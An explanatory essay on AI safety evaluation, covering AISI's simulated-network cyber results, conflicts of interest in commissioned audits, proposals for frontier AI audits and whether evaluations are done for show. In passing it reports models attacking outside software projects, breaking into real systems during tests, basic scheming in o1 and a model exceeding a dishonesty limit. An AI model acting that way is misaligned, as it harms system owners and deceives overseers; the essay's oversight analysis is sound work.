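AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network, on 1 December 2026, about three months after GPT-6 Astra went on the market and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra did. AISI had spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any.

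Those figures overstate what a customer could do to a real company. AISI switched off the safeguards and had no security team defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, so it could have told the company in time to affect the release. Even if it did, the results might not have changed anything, because they supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had already given both models.

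After the report came out, OpenAI could still tighten its monitoring or restrict who gets the advanced cyber functions. People outside the company had more to gain from the report, which may still have come in time for those defending company networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the centre's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

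The results could also affect how developers set safety margins for later models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after Sol. A developer that had tested Sol on this network and set its safety margin for gradual improvement would have had almost no warning of what Astra could do.

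## Does it matter who commissions and pays for the evaluation?

AISI, which published the Zero Energy results, is a government body, so its income doesn't depend on OpenAI. Many other safety evaluators work for the developer or under contract to it, so their income does depend on it. Researchers in other fields have measured how this kind of dependence affects results, and the strongest evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

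### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for filing false reports and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone should have cost, which suggested that auditors weren't taking all of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

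Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
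2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

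Near the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors had been making up numbers. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The invented readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

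| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

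Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

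How the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when emissions were over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up.

The researchers tested all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show that paying auditors from a neutral fund is enough on its own. They argue that each change needs the others. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and checks would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. The researchers tentatively estimate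 that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Drug trials and bond ratings

In medicine, the sponsor's influence is harder to see. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different funders. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet the usual checks of research methods found no weakness that explained the difference. The evidence on harmful side effects, the closest parallel to a safety evaluation, came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

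*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders, to test whether manufacturers' trials have better results simply because their drugs are better. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

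Most of this effect came from the choice of which trials to publish. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the sponsor's advantage shrank. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other research practices changed in the same period. A sponsor can therefore bias the published evidence even if every trial is sound. Likewise, an AI developer could mislead readers by commissioning ten sound tests and publishing only the seven with favorable results.

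Payment can also improve an evaluator's information. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched, and then the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to cut a borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. They rose only for issuers that probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

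Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interpreted the same change differently. He found that once issuers paid them, agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. He attributes this to the private information an agency can access through a contract with the issuer. If so, the higher ratings may have been more accurate.

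The two findings are compatible, since being paid by issuers could make a rating agency more lenient and also give it more information. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found looks like leniency, but it could also reflect what issuers shared, because those with the most to gain from a better rating also had the most reason to share good news. Outside testers of AI models face the same difficulty, because the company that can tell them the most about a model also has the strongest interest in what they conclude.

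### An audit that nobody commissioned

In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. None of the companies had asked for the test, and the researchers used the software as any paying customer could. The test photographs showed parliamentarians, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

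Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the group the software classified worst and the one it classified best. In 2018 these groups were always darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, respectively.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
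|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM did so in 66 days. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that naming companies matters but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may also have improved from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem.

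The companies also had an easy choice, because fixing the bias made their products more accurate for everyone and they could keep selling the old version while they worked on the new one. An AI developer with a bad safety result may instead have to delay a launch or make its product refuse more requests.

IBM had also tested its new version on its own replica of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The figures differed mainly because IBM had counted only the cases in which the software was at least 99% confident. IBM's figure wasn't false, but a customer who saw only that figure would have greatly overestimated the software's accuracy.

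As with patched jailbreaks, fixes prompted by a public audit may not extend beyond the problem the audit measured. The companies improved their systems on the task that the researchers had tested. The US standards agency NIST later examined 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

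### Who commissions AI safety evaluations

Gender Shades needed no permission because the software it tested was already on sale. Outsiders can also study a released AI model without permission, but only the developer can let them test an unreleased model, switch off a model's safeguards or read its full reasoning. This control over access gives the developer influence even over testers it doesn't pay.

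The table shows the usual terms, based on a survey by Brundage and colleagues of practice up to December 2025 and on the cases from 2025 and 2026. Individual contracts can differ.

| Who does the testing | Scope | Access | Publication | Retesting after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | The company decides | Potentially everything | The company decides | Whenever the company wants |
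| A paid contractor | The contract sets it | The contract sets it | Often a passage in the company's system card | If the company asks for it |
| A non-profit that takes no fee | Its own choice, within the access it gets | Often the same as any customer, sometimes an early version | Its own report, without confidential material | If the company supplies the new version |
| A government institute | Negotiated with the company | Sometimes internal documents and the model's reasoning | The institute, the company or both | In several rounds, if the company cooperates |

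Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders rarely know who could veto what. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards didn't name the outside evaluators, and that cards often left out how the testing was done. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Companies also often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

A few terms are public. Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days to comment, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve who they are. This gives the executives whose decisions are under review less control over the choice of reviewer, though the Trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance. OpenAI gave AISI generous access to its biological safeguards by letting it read the monitors' reasoning, but partly set the scope of the evaluation by supplying the forbidden questions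 for ChatGPT Agent.

No outside tester is known to have had the right to delay a launch until it had checked a fix. Apollo Research couldn't insist on testing the final Claude Opus 4 before its release, and AISI couldn't insist on a working copy of the updated GPT-5.5.

Control over publication has mattered in at least one case. AISI's report, but not OpenAI's system card, included a comparison showing that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects more often than its predecessor did. If AISI had been a contractor with no right to publish, the public might never have seen the comparison.

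### What companies and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models to 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. It left out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, so its results don't show who reports more about weapons or hacking.

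The researchers scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The way they collected the reports probably exaggerates this gap. They found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so these studies nearly always covered it, whereas a developer scored zero for any subject its report didn't mention.

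Comparing developers with their own past practice is more revealing. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers had already shown they could report it. In ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that build models, one interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental impact to avoid looking bad.

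Outsiders couldn't fill all the gaps. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject, because only the developers know whom they employ and on what terms. Outsiders also concentrated on popular models, mainly American and Chinese ones, and largely neglected the rest. Independent testing therefore works best for model behaviour that users can see, and is less useful for what happens inside the company, where many of the safety questions about internal use and stolen weights arise.

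### Access or independence?

A company's own evaluators have two large advantages. They can examine nearly everything, and they can speak to the people who make deployment decisions. Research on other evaluations suggests that this contact is one of the best predictors of whether findings are used. However, their employer can tell them to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as a basic conflict of interest. Decision-makers may also hear evaluators' concerns and go ahead anyway, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

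Independent testers can ask questions the company would prefer to avoid. But the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked from public documents, and they were independent partly because they had so little involvement in the deployment decision.

Testing for free doesn't fully solve the problem either. An unpaid tester that wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, much as Gujarat's auditors did with the plants that might rehire them. AISI published unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI still gave it an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is some evidence against this worry so far. But shutting out a government institute would embarrass a company, and a small non-profit has less of that protection.

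Evaluators can be independent and still work closely with the people who might act on their findings. Duflo and her colleagues were outsiders, but Gujarat's regulator approved the changes they tested and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The regulator was involved from the start, and the factories couldn't choose who measured their pollution.

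AI testing could use random rechecks, as Gujarat did. Developers would still do most of the testing, but an outside body would pick some of the tests at random, repeat them on the version due for release and publish any large differences from the developer's results. This would take much less time than a full evaluation. The chance of a recheck might also make developers' staff more careful. In Gujarat, auditors whose work had recently been checked reported more accurately even at plants in the old system.

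The idea would be harder to apply to AI because most AI tests, unlike pollution readings, have no standard method. Two honest teams could reach very different results just by counting a model's cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A recheck would be informative only if both sides had agreed beforehand on the prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring. Registering those choices in advance would also make it harder for a developer to leave out tests that went badly. Such omissions were the main source of bias in the drug trials Oostrom studied.

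### A proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a much larger reform, *frontier AI audits*, in which independent experts would use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects their weights and makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures rather than merely confirm the company's. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

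Because some audits dig deeper than others, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance in their proposal. The first is about the best that anyone does now, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the earliest examples. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

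To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a similar body does for the accountants of American public companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, also recommended third-party evaluation and *safe harbors*, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit that protection to auditors who follow good practice. Incidents in the summer of 2026, in which models under test broke into real systems, showed why this condition matters.

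Brundage and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their plan. Audits cost money, so if they remain voluntary, careful companies will bear a cost that careless ones avoid. There are too few qualified auditors, and rushing to hire more could lower standards. Audits could become a formality, and their conclusions could be out of date within days of a model update. The public may also take a clean report as a guarantee of safety, just as people often read too much into a clean audit of a company's accounts.

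Government auditors would avoid some of the commercial conflicts of interest, but the proposal relies mainly on private auditors because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with the technology, and because private auditing would spread power over AI more widely. Governments would set the minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. This division of labour is reasonable. However, some of the people proposing it work for organisations that could gain work from it, such as METR and Apollo Research. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is the kind of interest they want auditors to disclose.

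The most serious difficulty is still that companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives but don't list one among the requirements for independence. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which they cite, show the danger of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. There are so few leading AI developers that an auditor specialising in them could hardly avoid such dependence. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, who will face the same problem if a company can replace them after a bad report.

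A central fund could pay the auditors and an independent body could assign them, as in Gujarat. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste a lot of effort, because auditors need time to learn how a developer trains and protects its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a client takes a lot of work to learn about. An auditor could serve for several years, as long as the company couldn't dismiss it or decide whether to renew its term.

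Even an honest audit needs consequences to change what a developer does. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator, and a frontier AI auditor would have no comparable power to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits. Similar demand has worked for some consumer products, whose manufacturers pay for independent safety certification because customers avoid products without it. Demand for audits would put pressure on a developer that sells to governments and large companies, but much less on one that uses its most dangerous model only internally.

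## When is a safety evaluation done for show?

An audit that can't stop a release may still be worth paying for, because customers, investors and governments think better of a company that has had one. Sociologists have studied this kind of symbolic use since the 1970s, and most of their explanations don't require anyone to be lying.

### Why organisations collect information they don't use

In 1981 the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March pointed out that organisations treat information strangely. They collect more than they use, ignore much of what they have and then ask for more. They often gather the facts that justify a decision after they have made it. Feldman and March gave several reasons:

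- **Blame.** The person who asks for a report rarely has to write it or pay for it. If a decision goes wrong, people will criticise a manager who had too little information more than one who had too much.
- **Surveillance.** Organisations gather a lot of information to watch for surprises, with no particular decision in mind. Most of it turns out not to matter.
- **Mistrust.** People who supply information often want a particular outcome, so a sensible manager discounts what they supply.
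- **Signalling.** Outsiders can't easily see whether a manager chooses well, so they look at how the manager goes about choosing. As the blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises the argument, managers may work hard to gather information and then ignore it, because the volume serves as a measure of their competence.

Only the last of these is done for show. A developer that runs forty tests and acts on the result of one may be running the others to catch unexpected problems, and those tests are useful even if they find none.

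One way to judge whether a safety evaluation is done for show is to ask whether the company would have run it if it had to keep the result secret. In the hypothetical uplift example, a biosecurity team that wanted to know whether to build a filter would still have run the study, but a chief executive who wanted a reassuring page for the system card would not.

### Practices adopted for legitimacy

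*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how whole departments can exist mainly for appearances. People see certain structures, such as a personnel office or a safety programme, as marks of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains trust, money and some protection against accusations of negligence, whether or not the structures work. But following their rules strictly often interferes with ordinary work, so the organisation keeps the structures and carries on its daily work separately, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*.

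Inspection might reveal the gap between what a decoupled organisation says it does and what it actually does, so the organisation avoids inspection or turns it into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore information about how many patients they cure. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies often go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is easier than checking.

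Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. It is harder, for example, to tell whether a school has educated anyone than whether a car works. An AI developer's customers soon notice whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. On this theory, a developer would manage performance closely but let safety tests have little influence on its releases.

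One can look for decoupling by following a result through the company and asking who receives it, what that person can stop, and whether the procedure has ever interrupted anything. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India looks like decoupling, because Microsoft went ahead without the joint safety board's approval. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the opposite. A procedure that has never interrupted a launch is harder to interpret, since every model so far may have been safe enough to release.

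### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power describes how, starting in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He traces this growth to political demands for accountability and calls the results "rituals of verification".

Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they often check its system for checking itself. They may then certify that the right procedures exist, while the public believes they have certified the work. Power also describes two ways audits go wrong. The organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may come to dominate the work, so people concentrate on whatever the auditors can measure.

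An AI audit may be done for show if the auditors examine only the company's paperwork and not the model. They could truthfully certify that the company had written a risk report, consulted its advisers and obtained the right signatures, even if the model was dangerous. Even if they tested the model by counting how often it refused harmful requests, the company might train it to refuse more often without making it any harder to trick.

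Checking procedures still has some value. An auditor who did only that would have noticed that nobody had approved the test in India.

### Outside pressure and inside interest

Evaluation researchers had long recorded symbolic use without explaining why some organisations do more of it than others. In *Evaluation Use in Evaluation Systems*, Højlund (2015) suggests that the difference depends on how much outside pressure an organisation faces to evaluate, for example from funders or regulators, and how inclined it is to evaluate anyway because it produces things it can measure and is used to measuring them.

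| Outside pressure | Own inclination | Why it evaluates | Most likely use | Højlund's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Others require it | Symbolic, to protect the organisation's reputation | A small relief charity that depends on donors |
| High | High | It copies successful organisations | To defend its programmes, but also to improve them | A school or university |
| Low | Low | A new manager or consultant suggests it | Conceptual, or none | A secret service |
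| Low | High | It wants the answer | Instrumental | A large municipality |

The leading AI developers probably belong in the second row. They measure their models constantly, and governments and the public press them to show that the models are safe. Højlund would therefore expect them to use the same evaluations both to defend and to improve their products.

People within a single organisation can also use the same evaluation for different purposes. Højlund cites research by Christina Boswell on the European Commission, which found that managers tended to use knowledge symbolically in dealing with outsiders, while staff who did the core work used it more practically. Similarly, a chief executive could use an uplift study for publicity, while the engineer who maintains the filter uses it to decide what to fix.

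Højlund studied the European Commission through 58 interviews and more than a hundred documents, and found that it had set up evaluation mainly to show that it was accountable. Its staff still used the findings, but mostly for small changes to procedures, because the European Parliament and the Council decided on larger ones. Outside testers of AI models have had a similar influence, since developers fix the faults these testers find but rarely postpone a launch.

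In *Motivation to Adopt Evaluation Practice as a Determinant of Evaluation Use*, Kupiec and Wrońska (2024) tested Højlund's predictions on 23 Polish municipal government departments. As Højlund predicted, departments that used evaluations symbolically had adopted them under compulsion, and those that used them instrumentally had adopted them by choice. But conceptual use followed no clear pattern, and Kupiec and Wrońska judged the model's overall power to explain their cases "quite limited". Kupiec and colleagues also cite a study in which European Commission departments working under the same evaluation guidelines differed widely in how much they used the results. So a requirement to evaluate is weak evidence that an evaluation was done for show.

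### Do AI evaluations delay regulation?

These theories support the charge that AI safety evaluations are done for show. The developer chooses most of the tests, writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and publishes the results on launch day, when it is too late for anyone to object. Lawmakers see hundreds of pages of measurements and conclude that someone is managing the danger.

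Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies use evaluations as marketing and also offer them as a way of governing AI, and that people cite the results as evidence both for and against regulation. Companies and officials also talk about evaluations as if they were technical standards. A standard is a way of doing something that experts in the subject have agreed on, usually with the approval of a recognised body. Few AI evaluations have been through such a process. Abdu and Jacobs think that borrowing the authority of standards shifts power to AI companies from regulators and from specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights.

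Some campaigners who want a ban on superintelligent AI go further and argue that safety evaluation does more harm than good:

1. Finding a dangerous ability protects people only if something then stops the company from releasing the model. Where no law does this, the money and talent that go into testing would do more good in a campaign for such a law.
2. Evaluators let companies carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the companies should have to prove that their work is safe. Evaluators admit that their tests can't prove this.
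3. Outside testers depend on the companies for access and say little in public about extinction. Lawmakers may take their silence as a sign that the matter isn't urgent.

People who value evaluations reply that laws on AI do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. They also argue that legislators are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to run, but that if testers and methods already exist, a law only has to make the tests compulsory.

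One defender of evaluations compares AI with medicines. Americans could once sell almost any drug. In 1962, Congress gave the regulator much stronger powers by requiring manufacturers to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. A public scandal prompted the change, but earlier laws had already created an agency that could carry it out. On this view, evaluators are building a similar ability to regulate AI before a scandal creates the demand for it.

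The two sides mainly disagree about whether evaluations replace regulation or prepare the way for it, and there is some evidence for each view. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice, developers would compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, which would be hard if nobody had worked out how to test for it. But in June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into what it called the "pro-innovation, pro-science" CAISI and kept evaluation at the centre of its work, so a government can evidently keep the tests while losing interest in new rules. Nobody knows what legislators would have done without the tests.

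Findings by AISI and CAISI led developers to strengthen safeguards before launch, so the campaigners overstate one point when they say that outside evaluations have never constrained a model before release.

Their argument about the burden of proof is better, though it applies to some policies more than others. Under the policy Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, doubt about whether the model was safe counted against it. A company that acts only on proof of danger leaves everyone else to prove that its model is dangerous, however many tests it runs.

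The campaigners are also right to worry about false reassurance, and some people who disagree with much of their case share this worry. An official who hears that a model can't yet do something dangerous may relax, but the next model could be very different. For example, GPT-6 Astra performed very differently from GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest simulated network.

### Results before and after safeguards

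Even a reader who trusts a company's tests needs to know which version of the model was tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model twice. The first test uses a version that doesn't refuse requests, and shows roughly what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards. The second uses the version that customers get, and shows whether the safeguards work.

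Either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be incapable of causing harm, or a single trick may get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Having both results makes it much easier to judge how a company could release the model.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What this suggests for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or to publish the weights |
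| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe now, but a more capable model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to publish the weights |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the reports for leading models of 2024, they found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that the results were often "too vague to inform policy". Google reported tests for dangerous abilities only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. It said the model refused more often than earlier ones but didn't say how often. Google also let customers retrain the model on their own data, which could remove the safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for its ability to help with weapons,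 but didn't report how the safeguarded version did.

Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell which version the claim referred to. The ambiguity mattered a great deal because Meta published the model's weights. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

Practice has changed since then. In 2026, for example, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI reported how often GPT-6 Astra refused to help with attacks. A vague report doesn't prove that an evaluation was done for show, because a detailed account of the weapons information a model can provide could help people who want to misuse it. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give such details to government bodies instead. If a company shares them with nobody outside, it is less convincing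 when it says it left them out of the report for safety.

### Signs that separate show from use

Outsiders can't know an executive's intentions, but they can look for actions that a company would have little reason to take if its evaluation were only for show.

- **It states a result that would stop the release.** If no result could have changed the plan, the test wasn't informing the decision.
- **It fixes the threshold in advance.** This should include the test and the method of scoring, because a company can avoid crossing a fixed line by changing how it measures.
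- **It publishes bad results.** This sign is weaker than it looks, since a company can admit to a fault in order to seem honest and then release the model anyway.
- **It has a record of changed plans.** This is the best evidence, but a careful company whose models have all passed won't have one.

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model is a fair case to test them on, because Bowen and colleagues praised it as more thorough than the other companies' reports.

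The card shows the first sign, because a high rating for the risk that remained after safeguards would have stopped the launch. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated that risk medium or lower.

The second sign is only partly present. OpenAI had published that rule about a year earlier, but the rule described the risk levels in words, and OpenAI's own staff decided which level the test scores matched. Their judgement mattered because they rated o1 medium, the highest level at which OpenAI could still release the model.

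OpenAI published bad results in o1's system card, including detailed figures on chemical and biological dangers with and without safeguards, and Apollo Research's finding that o1 was capable of basic scheming. But the card doesn't describe what OpenAI had planned before the tests, so readers can't tell whether any result changed the release.

The evaluation of o1 was not just for show, because the model could have failed. It is less clear how bad its scores would have had to be for that to happen.

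### Can a show become binding?

A practice that begins as show can become real. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who publicly support an organisation's official image also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". A company might hire a safety researcher mainly to look respectable, but the researcher will probably still try to find dangerous models.

Kupiec and colleagues found several cases in which an evaluation imposed from outside later became useful. In the 1990s the US Congress required the education directorate of the National Science Foundation to evaluate its programmes. At first the directorate evaluated them only to satisfy Congress, but as its staff gained experience, evaluation became part of how they managed. Community groups working on HIV prevention also began evaluating to meet their funders' demands and later ran studies to improve their own work. Kupiec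 and colleagues suggest that outside pressure matters most when an organisation starts to evaluate, and that the organisation's own skills and purposes matter more later. These are selected cases, so they show that the change can happen but not how often it does.

A public promise also lets other people hold an AI company to its word. Staff can compare the promise with what they see at work and tell journalists, as people familiar with OpenAI's shortened safety tests did. After the release of Grok 4, a journalist pointed to xAI's Seoul promise, and the company published results the following month, though it may have planned to do so anyway. A court can also examine what a company promised. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has drawn attention to OpenAI's safety record, but that is far from a judge ordering a company to follow its own safety framework.

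A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it, as developers have done with their frameworks. A promise can bind a company only if people can tell when the company has broken it. Critics could show that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty because the limit was a number, but nobody could show that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause. xAI released the model despite its limit, so a precise promise isn't enough to bind a company either, but it did leave xAI with a breach to explain.

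## What commercial and legal pressures must a result outweigh?

xAI might have lost customers if it had held back Grok Code Fast 1 because of its dishonesty score. Executives weigh every bad test result against potential losses like this, and a simple calculation shows how such losses can determine the release decision before anyone runs the test.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A company would gain 100 from releasing its new model to everyone, 80 from releasing it only to vetted customers, and nothing from holding it back. If the model is dangerous, a full release will lead to harm that costs 2,000. Restricting access cuts the probability of that harm by four-fifths.

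If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of each option is:

- Full release: 100 − 2,000*p*
- Restricted release: 80 − 400*p*
- Holding back: 0

Restricting access gives up 20 in value and avoids 1,600*p* in expected harm, so it beats full release once *p* is above 1.25%. Holding back beats restricted release only when 400*p* is more than 80, so *p* must be above 20%.

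Before testing, the company puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 1%. It then runs a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, or about 14%, would be dangerous.

| What the company knows | Probability of danger | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back |
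|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test didn't flag the model | 0.2% | 96 | 79 | 0 |
| It has run no test | 1% | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| The test flagged the model | 14% | −178 | 24 | 0 |

Without the test, the company would release the model to everyone. A flag leads it to restrict access but not to stop the release, because the 14% probability of danger is below the 20% threshold for stopping. If the test flagged only 1% of safe models, a flag would raise that probability to 45%. Alternatively, a second flag from a test as accurate as the original and fully independent of it would raise the probability from 14% to 72%, though two tests by the same team would probably share some mistakes and so provide weaker evidence.

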